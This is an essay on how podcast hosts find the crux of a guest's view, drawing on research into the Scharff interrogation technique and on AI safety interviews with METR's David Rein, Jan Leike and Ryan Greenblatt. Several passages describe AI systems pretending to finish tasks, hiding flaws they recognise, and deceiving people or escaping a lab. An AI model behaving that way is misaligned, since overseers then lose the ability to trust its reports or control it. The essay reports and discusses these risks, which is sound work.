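Patel's main evidence for writing first is his own judgement that his AI interviews became "far better" after he published an essay on scaling, the practice of improving models by giving them more computing power and data. But other things had changed too. In *AMA*, he said the show improved mainly because it had become good enough for him to meet researchers, who then taught him things. Both explanations may be right, but it's hard to tell how much the essay contributed.

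Patel's question to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, better shows what preparation can do. Language models had memorised an enormous amount of human knowledge, and Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice connections between fields. His example was Don Swanson, a researcher who saw that the effects of magnesium deficiency resembled what happens during a migraine and suggested magnesium as a treatment. Patel asked why the models hadn't made discoveries like that.

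The question is good because a general reply about how capable the models are doesn't answer it. In *AMA* Patel discussed it with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two friends who worked at Anthropic. Bricken wondered whether models were bad at knowing which memories to store. Douglas thought that learning to predict text gives a model flexible knowledge but not necessarily the skill of research, and that models would need, "at a minimum", substantial reinforcement learning on similar work before they could do research. His answer comes close to a position on question Q from the worked example, and it is much more useful than a statement of confidence because later systems could prove it wrong.

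Patel doesn't seem to have adopted the boldest version of his plan. In 2026 he wrote that podcasting had trained him not to make assertions. He invites the guest to make a point, then pushes back or asks for clarification. So he forms his view beforehand but doesn't necessarily open with it. This is probably the better order, because guests give their own reasons before hearing his.

Patel keeps pushing back, which is his clearest difference from Wiblin, whose rule is to make one objection. Preparation could make further rounds worthwhile, because a host who knows the literature can raise a new objection each time, giving the guest less reason to repeat the last answer.

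### What happens when an interviewer shows what he knows

Psychologists have tested a related idea in experiments on the methods of Hanns Scharff, who interrogated captured Allied airmen for the German air force during the Second World War. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has published a summary by one of the researchers. Scharff noticed that prisoners tried to say little and to work out what he wanted so that they could avoid telling him, but they saw no point in hiding what he already knew.

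He therefore kept things friendly and often opened with a long, detailed story that showed how much he knew. He made claims and waited for the prisoner to confirm or deny them, and he pretended that anything new was unimportant or already known to him.

May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, reports an experiment he ran with Pär Anders Granhag on 93 psychology students in Kiel. Each student played an informant phoning a police contact about a radical group's plan to bomb a shopping centre. The students had 24 pieces of information in front of them and didn't know that the interviewer already had 12 of these. They were supposed to sympathise with the group, so they had to reveal enough to get help from the police but not too much. They could withhold information but not invent any.

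With two of the groups, the interviewer used Scharff's methods, reciting the 12 known facts, asking an open question about what the informant could add, and making three claims, such as that the attack would take place on 27 December. One group heard the open question before the claims, and the other heard it after. With the third group, the interviewer asked the students to say what they knew, and then asked three specific questions on the same points as the claims, repeating any they didn't answer. All three groups got a final chance to add something.

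| Average per interview | Facts, open question, claims | Facts, claims, open question | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pieces after the first open question | 2.28 | 2.73 | 0.58 |
| New pieces after the claims or specific questions | 1.19 | 1.43 | 0.65 |
| New pieces after the final open question | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| New pieces in total, out of 12 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 1.84 |
| New pieces the students thought they had revealed | 3.22 | 3.20 | 4.39 |
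| Length in minutes | 5.76 | 6.00 | 2.90 |

The Scharff interviews produced more than twice as much new information. They also lasted twice as long, but the interviewer spent most of the extra three minutes reciting facts, so the students didn't have much more time to talk. About four-fifths of the extra information came from the students' answers to the first open question.

Students who faced direct questions thought they had revealed 4.39 new pieces of information, but had revealed only 1.84. They didn't know what the police already knew, so they presumably repeated much of it. Students who had just heard the 12 known facts could skip them. If so, some of the gain came from steering the informants towards what was missing, and they may not have become any more willing to talk.

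This effect should carry over to a willing podcast guest. A researcher who doesn't know what the host has read will start with the basics and may spend an hour on them. If the host summarises the published argument in a minute and asks what it omits, the guest can start with the omissions. Wiblin uses guests' other interviews in much the same way.

Scharff's methods also work by making it seem pointless to withhold information, which matters less when the guest isn't withholding any. *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, covers three more experiments, with 60, 119 and 200 participants. In the largest, the researchers varied how willing and able the informants were to share information. Scharff's technique drew out more new information overall, especially from the less cooperative informants.

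Research on a different technique for interviewing suspects suggests the same thing. *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*, from the University of Gothenburg, reports that innocent participants shared just as much whether or not the interviewer presented evidence. An academic who comes on a podcast to explain their work is more like these participants than like a half-willing informant.

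An employee of an AI company may be somewhere in between. According to *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews*, interviewees often want both to cooperate and to protect themselves, and the same information can serve one aim and damage the other. A safety researcher, for example, might want the public to understand a risk but also want to keep their job. Showing such a guest what is already public could make them more forthcoming, because they can see that discussing it reveals nothing new.

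The experiments give less support to presenting a view and asking the guest to refute it. In the one with 119 participants, interviewers who made only correct claims drew out more new information than those who mixed correct and incorrect claims. But an informant has good reason to leave a police officer's mistake uncorrected, while a researcher will usually correct a host who has misunderstood their field. That difference alone makes me wary of using this result against Patel.

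A host also gains nothing by announcing how much he has read, and a specific question is probably better proof of preparation. May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, ran two experiments with 60 participants each. Some interviewers said they already had most of the important information and then recited it, while others just recited it. The participants who heard no announcement thought the interviewer knew more, and they searched less actively for gaps in his knowledge. The experiments measured only impressions, because the interviewer ended each call before the participant could reveal anything.

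Luke (2020), in *A meta-analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, pooled the experiments on Scharff's methods and concluded that they bring out more new information. He also wanted measures that correspond more clearly to practical outcomes. The lack of such measures is the biggest problem with the evidence for an interviewer looking for cruxes. The informants in Kiel chose which facts to reveal from a list, whereas a guest has no such list and may not know what their crux is.

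The two kinds of interview also differ ethically. Informants questioned by Scharff's methods underestimate how much new information they have revealed, which suits the police. A podcast guest will hear the recording, and may not come back if the host got more out of them than they meant to share.

### What experts leave out

Willing experts also leave things out, often without noticing. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites research which found that medical experts typically omit about 70% of the critical and analytical decisions when they describe a procedure to novices. This is probably because experience has made these decisions largely unconscious. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering them. The interviewer takes the expert through the task and asks what they need to know at each point. Surgeons interviewed this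 way described 22% more steps on average than they did without prompting.

That is a useful gain, but it may leave most of the gap. If both figures applied to the same task, an expert who mentioned 30 of 100 decisions unprompted would mention about 37 with prompting. (The figures come from different studies and count different things, so this is only a rough guide.)

The method also takes far more work than a podcast. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviewing a group of experts, typically more than 15, over about three to six months. The interviewers go through the operation in order, prompt for missing information, and ask about errors and about which step matters most to the patient. A podcast host has one guest for an afternoon, but he can still ask a forecaster where people usually go wrong, or which step of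 the argument matters most. Either question is quite close to asking for a crux.

This research supports Patel's habit of building things from scratch. A published description of an algorithm may omit a decision that its inventor makes automatically, but someone writing the code has to make that decision before the program will run. Patel can then ask the guest about it. The findings apply best to questions about how researchers do their work, such as how they decide an experiment isn't worth running.

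Asking an expert for missing details works less well for forecasts than for skills such as surgery. Other surgeons can watch an operation and check whether the description was complete, but nobody can watch a researcher arrive at a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the host keeps asking for missing reasons, the guest may give some that played no part in the forecast.

### When preparation leads the witness

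Police interviewers face a similar problem, and some experiments suggest that they do better knowing nothing about the case. Rivard and colleagues (2016) found that interviewers who knew nothing about a mock crime got more correct information from witnesses than interviewers who had been given correct details beforehand. The only difference the researchers found in the interviewers' behavior was that the uninformed ones were more likely to open with a question that didn't suggest an answer.

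*Ignorance is bliss when conducting witness interviews* (2016) attributed the result to the summaries the informed interviewers had read, which led them to stop before collecting every detail. Nearly 350 people took part in the study, according to FIU News.

The apparent conflict with the Scharff experiments probably comes from how the interviewers used their knowledge. Scharff's imitators told the informant what they knew and asked for more, while the informed interviewers in the witness study seem to have used their knowledge to decide when they had heard enough. A podcast host who has read a guest's essays can easily make the same mistake. He recognises the start of a familiar argument, assumes he knows the rest and moves on, so he may miss a qualification the guest has never published.

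An interviewer's false beliefs may do more lasting damage. In *The delayed impact of informed versus blind interviewing on eyewitness memory* (2024), students watched a mock crime, were interviewed about it a week later, and recalled it again a week after that. Those whose interviewers knew nothing about the crime recalled more details than those whose interviewers had been given false information. Their accounts were also more accurate, but only when the researchers had warned the interviewers against suggestive questions.

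A researcher who has held a view for ten years is much harder to mislead than a student who has watched one video. But the risk is greater when the host asks about something the guest has never worked out, such as which of their reasons matters most, because the guest may adopt a plausible answer that the host suggests. So a host should first ask an open question about the guest's reasons and then give his own view, as Patel says he now does.

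### Listeners who haven't done the reading

A well-prepared host may also leave his listeners behind. Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things* praises Patel for refusing to "dumb things down for any audience". Patel told Bricken and Douglas after their first episode that it was his favourite so far, but might be too technical to be popular. When it went viral, he concluded that people want to hear the conversation he would have with his friends over dinner, and that stopping to explain things for the audience is "annoying and patronizing".

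One reader disagreed strongly, because they often didn't have time to pause an episode and look things up, and they liked hearing how experts describe the basics. Patel later conceded in *AMA* that the conversation had "passed over some things", and that several listeners had written blog posts and made flashcards to explain them. He added definitions and commentary in the margins of *The Scaling Era* for the same reason.

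We can't tell from the episode's popularity how many people understood it. Explanations can also help the host. Two people who use a term like "automated AI research" may mean different things by it, and neither will notice until one of them has to define it. A host who asks for a definition might discover that an apparent disagreement about timing is really about what would count as automated AI research.

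### Learning from the people he interviews

Patel's preparation has made him part of the community he interviews. In *AMA* he told Bricken and Douglas that the podcast's output came from them and a few others "feeding me ideas and nudges" in a group chat and in person. He was surely exaggerating, but he also said he probably wouldn't cover AI as much if he hadn't moved to San Francisco. What he learns from researchers improves his interviews, and better interviews help him meet more researchers.

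This preparation makes his questions better informed, but it may also lead him to share his guests' assumptions. If he tries out a take on a friend at Anthropic, the friend will find the technical mistakes but may not question an idea that nearly everyone at AI companies accepts. Language models probably don't help much, since they tend to give the standard answer to a basic question. Two people who share most of their assumptions can have an excellent argument about one they dispute, but a listener who rejects a shared assumption won't hear why they believe it.

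Patel said in *AMA* that, in the previous week, conversations with researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, had changed some of his fundamental views about a possible intelligence explosion. But people at Epoch also spend their working lives thinking about AI progress. Someone who thinks the whole way of forecasting it is mistaken is less likely to be in the group chat, so Patel would have to seek them out, as he set out to do with China.

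## Daniel Filan's case for working through the research step by step

A host who shares a guest's assumptions can still question them if the guest has written the argument down. He can go through it in order and ask why each step is there, including the steps he agrees with. Filan does roughly this on AXRP. In December 2022 he wrote that he tries to bring out researchers' underlying views about why their work matters and which lines of research are more or less promising.

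At the time, he was announcing a second podcast, *The Filan Cabinet*. AXRP (2022) had introduced it two months earlier as a show where he would talk to anyone about anything, starting with a man who had just lost a congressional primary in Oregon. Filan described its purpose as modelling "other people's models of things". This is a modest aim, because he only needs to understand accurately what the guest believes and why, without changing the guest's mind or working out who is right.

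The second show was also practice for the first, AXRP. To release episodes faster, Filan did less research for each one and published no transcripts. For AXRP, he publishes transcripts and reads closely enough to ask about footnotes and appendices and to recall what a guest once wrote on a personal blog.

### What a written argument gives the interviewer

A host can question each part of a typical AI safety paper separately. The researchers define something, such as deception, choose a way to measure it, run the experiment and report a result. Then they connect the result to catastrophe, often in a sentence or two of the introduction. One sceptic might accept everything except the connection to catastrophe, while another might think the definition was wrong. If the host asks only about the conclusion, the two will sound alike.

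Patel looks for the disputed step by writing his own argument and letting the guest attack it, but the guest may not accept the steps. Filan instead works through the steps in the guest's own research, which the guest has already defended in public and can't easily dismiss as the host's framing. His questions also tend to be narrow enough to answer. Guests are likely to respond to "How dangerous is AI?" with a speech, whereas a question about how the researchers handled failed attempts has a specific answer that the guest probably knows.

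But the steps that support a paper's result may not be the ones that support the author's worry about AI, so a host could question every page and never reach the crux. How well the method works depends on how often Filan asks how a detail relates to the researcher's larger view.

### David Rein on how long a task AI can finish

Filan (2026), in *47*, interviewed David Rein, one of the researchers behind METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a suitable human expert two hours. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When Filan and Rein recorded the episode in late September 2025, the best models had reached about two hours.

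Filan began by asking for examples: "what's a thing that takes seconds?" Rein described picking out which of several files probably contains a password. A task that takes a few minutes might be writing a short script to process a table of data. In a task that takes about eight hours, a model has to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it.

Filan noticed that these examples were all close to programming and asked why. Rein said that the dangers METR worries about most depend on these skills, that AI companies concentrate on them, and that a computer can score the answers. He accepted that this choice might make AI look more capable at other work than it is. Later he listed an open question for METR, which was how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on messier ones. This is question Q from the worked example, and Rein had no settled answer to it, so anyone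 who cites the time horizon as proof that Q is true is going further than he did.

Between two of the examples, Filan had also asked what counts as the time a task takes people. METR recruits people with relevant expertise, discards their failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. (If three people take 1, 2 and 32 hours, the ordinary average is nearly 12 hours, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 32, which is 4.)

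Filan thought that discarding the failures might hide differences in difficulty. Plenty of people can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes. People who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may need about as long. The two tasks would get the same length, though far fewer people can solve the equation.

Rein called this a fantastic question and said METR wanted to leave expertise out. Other benchmarks already measure it, and models do well on them. Models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet they failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He hoped task length would measure something closer to "agency", perhaps the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted this was hard to define precisely.

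So a question about averaging led Rein to say what he believed AI lacked. He returned to that belief more than an hour later, when Filan suggested measuring a task's difficulty by what it would cost to hire someone to do it. Rein replied that before calculators, that measure would have made multiplying ten-digit numbers look far beyond any machine. He gave the same reason in answer to two quite different questions, which is decent evidence that the choice of measure is based on it.

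### From the measurement to the danger

Rein said METR's main worry was that recursive self-improvement might make progress too fast for anyone to check whether the systems were safe. Filan asked how he could use the time horizon to tell when that was about to happen. Rein offered a rough threshold of 40 hours, a working week, but then said, "we don't really know, is my answer". He said he would have been more confident before METR's randomised trial with open-source software developers. The developers misjudged how much AI was helping them, and on average it slowed them down by about 20%.

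Rein did change his mind about the threshold, and he named the evidence that persuaded him, but he didn't say that the change made him less worried.

Filan then raised what seems to be the most important objection in the episode. If an AI needs to be good at five things to improve itself, there is an enormous difference between being able to do four of them and all five, and METR's tasks might not cover the fifth. To use invented figures, suppose each of the five takes up a fifth of a research project, and AI does four of them 100 times faster. The project still takes 0.2 + 0.8/100, or about 21%, of the original time, so research goes less than five times faster. Once AI can do the fifth as well, research goes 100 times faster.

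Rein agreed that this was "a pretty legit concern". He hoped that METR's tasks were varied enough for the results to carry over to skills it hadn't measured. Filan suggested setting aside a fifth of the tasks and checking whether scores on the rest predicted scores on that fifth. Rein added that the tasks set aside would have to differ from the others in some systematic way. METR hadn't tried this. By the end of the exchange, they had outlined an experiment that bears directly on a disputed step.

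A later note also suggests that the questions about definitions were worthwhile. Less than three weeks after the episode came out, METR (2026) published a note by one of the paper's main authors on how people misread it. One mistake was to think that the time horizon is how long an AI can work independently. Filan's question about whose time METR was counting would have helped listeners avoid that mistake. The author also thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were, and reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which works out to a doubling about every three and a half months. In September, Rein had guessed, with very low confidence, that the recent trend was a doubling every four months.

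At the end, Filan asked whether he should have asked anything else. Rein wondered whether measuring capabilities would still be useful once AIs could do AI research well, or whether the risk would then be at its "maximum." He said the risk probably wouldn't be, because people would still monitor the systems and use at least basic methods to control them.

This was one of the few times Rein came close to saying how dangerous he thought very capable AI would be. The obvious next question was whether he would put the risk at its maximum after all if monitoring failed. Filan instead said "Sounds cool" and asked how listeners could follow METR's work.

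### Two interviews about one plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align systems much smarter than humans. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it was trustworthy, and put it to work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

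In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the money but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, and he didn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. Filan (2023), in *24*, and Wiblin therefore had a real disagreement to investigate when they each interviewed Leike that summer.

The two interviews aren't a fair comparison of Filan's and Wiblin's methods, because Wiblin went second and knew about Filan's interview. He told Leike that, for "product differentiation", he would concentrate on what people outside AI safety might ask. He also asked Leike many questions from listeners.

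| Subject | What Leike told Filan | What Leike told Wiblin |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI researcher would do | Take over one type of task after another, up to 99% or 99.9% of the work | Help with alignment once AIs can do research, which he expects to happen anyway |
| Judging the AI's work | Judging research is easier than doing it, but a test he favours lacks true "ground truth" | Judging research is easier than doing it |
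| Chances | 85% that some version of the plan works, up from about 60% a year earlier | The plan is "pretty likely" to work; the chance of a very bad outcome from AI is probably between 10% and 90% |
| Progress expected after two years | Know which techniques to use, with mostly engineering left | Wiblin didn't ask |
| If the team misses its goal | Tell the public, then work out what to do | Show all the evidence, bring the AI companies together and slow down |
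| Best argument against the plan | Filan raised objections of his own | The AI researcher may arrive too late to help |
| Release of ChatGPT | Filan didn't ask | It would probably have been better to wait a little |

### What Filan's questions added

Filan picked out the phrase "human-level automated alignment researcher" and asked, "What should I imagine here?" Leike said the AI would take over types of task, not replace whole employees. To get a lot out of it, the team would need to automate at least 99% of the tasks. As in the example of the five skills, if people still have to do 1% of the work themselves, total output can't rise more than a hundredfold.

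Filan then presented a sceptic's argument. A useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards goals and understand how AIs go wrong, and a system with all those abilities might already be dangerous. If OpenAI could align that system, what problems would be left for it to solve?

Leike wasn't sure he understood, and explained why the AI wouldn't need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole project. Leike said people could supply the context and judge each suggestion. He said the AI would be less capable than one trained to pursue the whole project, but that this was acceptable because it didn't have to compete in a market.

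Filan repeated his original question in plainer words. This time Leike answered that the remaining problem was superintelligence itself. He said he didn't know what a solution would look like and didn't think anyone else did. The first AI researcher would only have to align its slightly smarter successor, which would do the same for the next.

These answers make the dispute with thezvi much more specific. The plan works only if AIs become useful for alignment research before they become good at deceiving people or escaping from the lab. Leike called that order an empirical question. It looks like a double crux, or close to one, because a sceptic who expected the useful skills well before the dangerous ones would have much less reason to object.

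But Wiblin reached the same point without the technical build-up. He asked whether an AI might learn to break out and cause a disaster before it was much help to Leike's team, an objection he said he hadn't seen elsewhere. Leike replied that he was "pretty optimistic" that the useful work would come first, a plainer statement of his position than any he gave Filan on the subject.

Filan's method has a clearer advantage on how people would judge the AI's research. Leike told both hosts that judging is easier than doing, much as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one. He also described to both a test in which researchers plant a flaw in a piece of work, such as computer code. They train one copy of a model to tell flawed versions from sound ones, and ask another copy to list any flaws it finds. Suppose the first copy detects 90 of 100 planted flaws and the second lists only 60.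 The gap of 30 suggests the model can recognise problems it doesn't report.

Wiblin asked how Leike knew that both copies were aware of the flaws. Leike said they start from the same model, and Wiblin accepted this answer.

Filan worried that people would train the AI to find whatever looks like a flaw to them. If both copies learned to do this, they would agree almost perfectly and the gap would be tiny, but both would miss the flaws that look fine to a human. Leike said the worry was valid and that his team could measure it. He added that if an AI plants the flaws, researchers do have "ground truth", provided they can trust that the altered version is worse. Filan pointed out that this relies on people being right when the AI convinces them that something is bad. Leike conceded that he probably shouldn't have used the term "ground truth".

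Leike didn't give up the test, and he thought there were other ways to become very confident in it. But Filan found the assumption it depends on by asking several questions in a row about one technical point. When Leike later told Wiblin that you know which code is worse "because you made it worse", he left the qualification out. That simplification is fair when a person plants an obvious bug, but much less safe when an AI plants subtle flaws in alignment research, the case Leike cared about most.

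Filan's reading also helped him discover that Leike had changed his mind. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement mentioned that helpful assumptions about generalisation (how a model behaves on tasks unlike those in its training) might fail. Filan remembered a blog post in which Leike had planned not to rely on generalisation. Leike confirmed this, but said he now thought researchers might be able to understand generalisation well enough to use it. He added that Sutskever had often raised the question. Wiblin got a good explanation of the same research, but his listeners didn't learn that Leike's plan had changed.

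### What Wiblin's questions added

Wiblin asked Leike to play devil's advocate against his own plan. Leike first suggested that automated researchers might arrive too late to help, then said that even if this were true, his team would probably do the same things. By the definition of a crux, then, this concern isn't one for his choice of work. No other answer in either interview shows as clearly whether something is a crux, and Wiblin got it by asking one general question.

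A listener asked Leike whether releasing ChatGPT had raised or lowered the risk of extinction. Leike said the question was hard, but that it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later. He was criticising his employer's most successful product, so he was probably being sincere. He was more guarded about a tweet in which he had urged people to pause before connecting language models to everything. OpenAI had opened GPT-4 to plugins a couple of days after the tweet, and a listener asked whether people within the company disagreed. Leike replied that the tweet was ambiguous and that plugins added nothing fundamentally new.

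Wiblin noticed that many of his listeners' questions were about policy, and said he was drawn to such questions himself because he often didn't understand the technical details. That was useful here, because a host who follows a technical plan step by step has little reason to ask when OpenAI should have released its chatbot. Filan did ask what would happen if the team missed its deadline, but Wiblin pressed further on who could delay a dangerous system and whether the rest of the company would listen.

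Leike told both Wiblin and Filan that he had become more optimistic partly because reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings become its training signal, had worked much better than he expected. He also told each of them that its failure would have been a reason for pessimism. This is probably the best evidence in either interview about what his confidence depended on. Both hosts got it by asking why he was optimistic when so many others weren't, without needing the technical detail.

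Filan came closest to measuring the disagreement when he cited a play-money prediction market that gave the plan a 15% chance. Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, and put the chance that some version would eventually work at 85%. Some of the 70-point gap therefore came from the difference between the two questions. Filan then challenged two of Leike's reasons for trusting language models, but he didn't ask how far the 85% would fall if either was wrong.

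### Guests who already share the worry

Going through an argument step by step works best when the host and guest disagree about some of the steps. Filan and Rein disagreed about very little. Rein thought most of Filan's objections were reasonable, and Filan has himself worked at METR. Neither had any reason to dwell on whether runaway AI progress is worth worrying about. A listener who doubts that it is will learn much more about how METR measures tasks than about why those measurements matter.

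In *48*, Filan (2026) talked to Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which helps make AI more capable by selling training environments to leading AI developers. They discussed whether giving AIs property rights would encourage people to align them, and compared AIs and humans with British settlers and Tasmanians. Near the end, they discussed how Assadi thinks an existential catastrophe could happen. It would be worth asking a guest like this that question first, since the host and guest may agree on less of the answer.

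AXRP also seems to prompt little public argument. GreaterWrong's *AXRP* page, which lists the transcripts posted to LessWrong, shows no comments on the episodes about AI governance, suing AI companies or compact proofs. The episode with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt on controlling untrustworthy AIs has ten. Comment counts don't measure how many people listen, and a small expert audience may suit guests who want to talk about technical problems. But an hour of careful answers is less useful if nobody who disagrees examines them.

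Many disagreements about AI risk aren't in any paper, but a host can use the same method on other kinds of writing. In AXRP's *50* (2026), released in August 2026, Filan discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario for how superhuman AI might arrive and what it might do, with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. They went through the forecast in stages, from why superhuman AI might come in 2027 to whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and then turned to what Lifland now thinks about the speed of the transition. People who expect a catastrophe have good reason to write out how it would happen, but someone who expects AI to turn out roughly all right may never have written down the steps, which would leave Filan much less to work through.

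## Restating the guest's view and building the strongest version of it

A host can't work through an argument the guest has never written down, but he can put it into his own words and ask whether he has it right. This is restatement, and people often confuse it with two other practices. Passing the Ideological Turing Test means stating an opponent's view so well that its holders can't tell you from one of their own. Steelmanning means building the strongest version of an opposing view, whether or not anyone who holds the view would recognise it. (The name plays on "straw man", a feeble version of an argument that is easy to knock down.)

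The guest judges whether a restatement is right, and people who share the guest's view judge whether someone has passed an Ideological Turing Test. Usually only the person who built a steelman judges it, and that person disagrees with the view.

### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in *The Ideological Turing Test* (Bet On It, first published on Econlib, 2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had told an interviewer that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested testing this by joining five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass among five libertarians. Readers who guessed at random would pick the impostor about 17% of the time, so Caplan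 would pass if his share of the vote was close to that.

Caplan called the ability to pass his ideological Turing test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", but he thought the test was less reliable for highly idiosyncratic views. This is a problem with AI risk researchers because some hold such unusual combinations of views that it would be hard to find five other people who share them for the test's chat room.

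Within days Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to write like a liberal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He pointed out that they already knew he was a libertarian, and that he hadn't used much aggressive rhetoric. If he was right about the rhetoric, readers were judging his tone as well as his reasons. A host could do well on a test like that by copying how a guest talks, without learning what the guest's conclusion depends on.

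Restatement avoids this problem because the guest can say which reasons are wrong. A commenter on Econlib described debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each speaker had to interview the other and restate their position to the other's satisfaction. Podcasts rarely have such a rule, so the host has to notice whether the guest is satisfied or just being polite.

### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned restatement into a procedure for criticising someone fairly. He credited it to Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. The steps are:

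1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points you agree on, especially any that most people would dispute.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then say what you think is wrong.

Dennett explained the reason for the rules in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, an extract from one of his books. People who are sure their opponent is confused tend to read the opponent's argument uncharitably and attack an easy target, which usually has little to do with the real dispute. Dennett admitted that he didn't always follow the rules himself.

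The second step is the most useful for finding a crux, because a belief that both people hold can't by itself explain why they disagree. If a host and a guest both expect AI to automate AI research by 2031, they can stop arguing about dates and look for another source of their disagreement.

The first step of Rapoport's rules sets a standard that is slightly too flattering for an interview. A guest who wishes they had put it that way has heard a better version of their view than the one they gave, and may adopt it on the spot. The host needs an accurate version, including the weak parts. He would learn more from a guest who replied, "That's kind of you, but I'm mostly going on instinct." The rules suit written criticism, where the target can't reply until the piece is out. A guest can object immediately, so the host can be blunter.

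### Whether to improve the guest's argument

Steelmanning goes further than Rapoport's first step, since the person doing it may replace the argument altogether. The best defences of steelmanning come from the comments on *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad*, a LessWrong post that criticises it. One commenter argued that readers of a philosophy paper mostly want to know whether its conclusion is true. If the paper's argument fails but a similar one works, a critic who refutes only the first hasn't helped them much.

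Another commenter applied this to AI risk. People who find the first arguments they hear unconvincing may stop reading, so those who know the arguments best will mostly be people who accept them. A sceptic's objection can therefore sound naive but still contain an important point, and a host who knows the literature could help bring it out.

The fullest defence of this practice came from a commenter who had spent more than an hour arguing about free will with a religious acquaintance. The commenter held that free will is compatible with a world governed by fixed laws, and the acquaintance kept objecting. At the end, the acquaintance said they believed people have free will even though God knows the future perfectly. The acquaintance had agreed with the substance all along but disliked the wording. If they had offered this version earlier, the two could have spent the hour on their real disagreements.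 The commenter also found that people respond better to a suggested rewording than to a series of questions meant to expose their mistake, which tend to make them stop talking.

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger grants that steelmanning is a useful skill, but he doesn't think people should use it in most arguments. One commenter says it is sensible to consider the best arguments for a claim you doubt, but people rarely state their claims precisely in conversation, so it's easy to slide into discussing a different claim that you find more plausible. The commenter warns that this does the most harm when a view depends on unfamiliar background assumptions. In that case, what seems plausible to the host is a poor guide to what the guest thinks.

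*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* takes the opposite position. One reader asked how anyone could strengthen ideas they didn't understand.

Bensinger's position is stronger if the aim is to find a crux. Take the woman who favours school uniforms because she thinks they reduce class distinctions. Suppose a host finds this weak and offers a stronger argument, that uniforms save parents money. She agrees that it's a good point. They spend 20 minutes on the price of clothes, and the host shows that uniforms cost more. She still favours uniforms, because saving money was never her reason.

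The free-will story doesn't count against this, because the host there didn't know what the acquaintance actually believed. A host can safely suggest a better argument if he says he is doing so and asks whether it is the guest's reason. If the guest says no, the host has at least ruled out one reason. The commenter also advised keeping track of whatever fits worst with your current interpretation. If someone talks about "cake" and then mentions putting it in their purse, they probably mean something else by the word. A host can do this aloud by saying, "I think you mean this, but then I don't see why you said that."

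Even so, it's hard to be this deliberate in conversation. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning*, who teaches undergraduates to read charitably, had basically never paused a conversation to choose between steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test. Restating everything would also be maddening. Another critic of charitable interpretation gave the example of Alice saying that it's raining and Bob asking whether she means that some sort of precipitation may be coming from the sky.

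### Greenblatt corrects Patel

When Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt in August 2026, one of his restatements was wrong but useful. They had been arguing about why AIs sometimes pretend to have finished a task. Patel thought the AIs might just be unable to do it, since a teenager will also bluff when the work is too hard. Greenblatt replied that a well-aligned AI would admit it was struggling.

Patel then tried to describe the danger: AIs would do AI research before they were good enough at it, and their mistakes would reward later AIs for cheating. He called this "a bit of a reframing for me" and reduced it to one problem, that the AIs weren't very careful or capable researchers and engineers.

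Greenblatt put it a little differently. In his version, AIs are superb at the parts of AI research that are easiest to check. They are decent at the parts that are somewhat harder to check, where people find ways around the problems, and this is enough to keep progress fast. But making AIs safe also takes subtle work with results that are hard to check, such as thinking through what risks a new training method might create later. The AIs do this work carelessly and build successors that are more misaligned and better at making things look fine. Greenblatt thought even the current staff of AI companies might not have a good grasp of all this work. He said it is much easier to hire someone who can improve part of the training process than someone who can think carefully about such risks.

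Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose that, without help from AI, researchers would build dangerously capable systems in ten years and finish the safety work needed to control them in four years.

| | Dangerous systems arrive after | Safety work finished after |
|---|---|---|
| People work alone | 10 years | 4 years |
| AIs double the speed of both | 5 years | 2 years |
| AIs make checkable research 10 times faster and safety work twice as fast | 1 year | 2 years |

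In Patel's version, the AIs are mediocre at everything and don't speed up progress much, so the safety work still gets done with three years to spare, while in Greenblatt's version it gets done a year late. Making the AIs more capable wouldn't necessarily help if they improved mainly at work that is easy to check.

The correction also complicates question Q from the worked example. Both researchers would be more worried if skills from checkable tasks carried over to other work. But that should also make AIs better at the safety work, which would reduce the risk.

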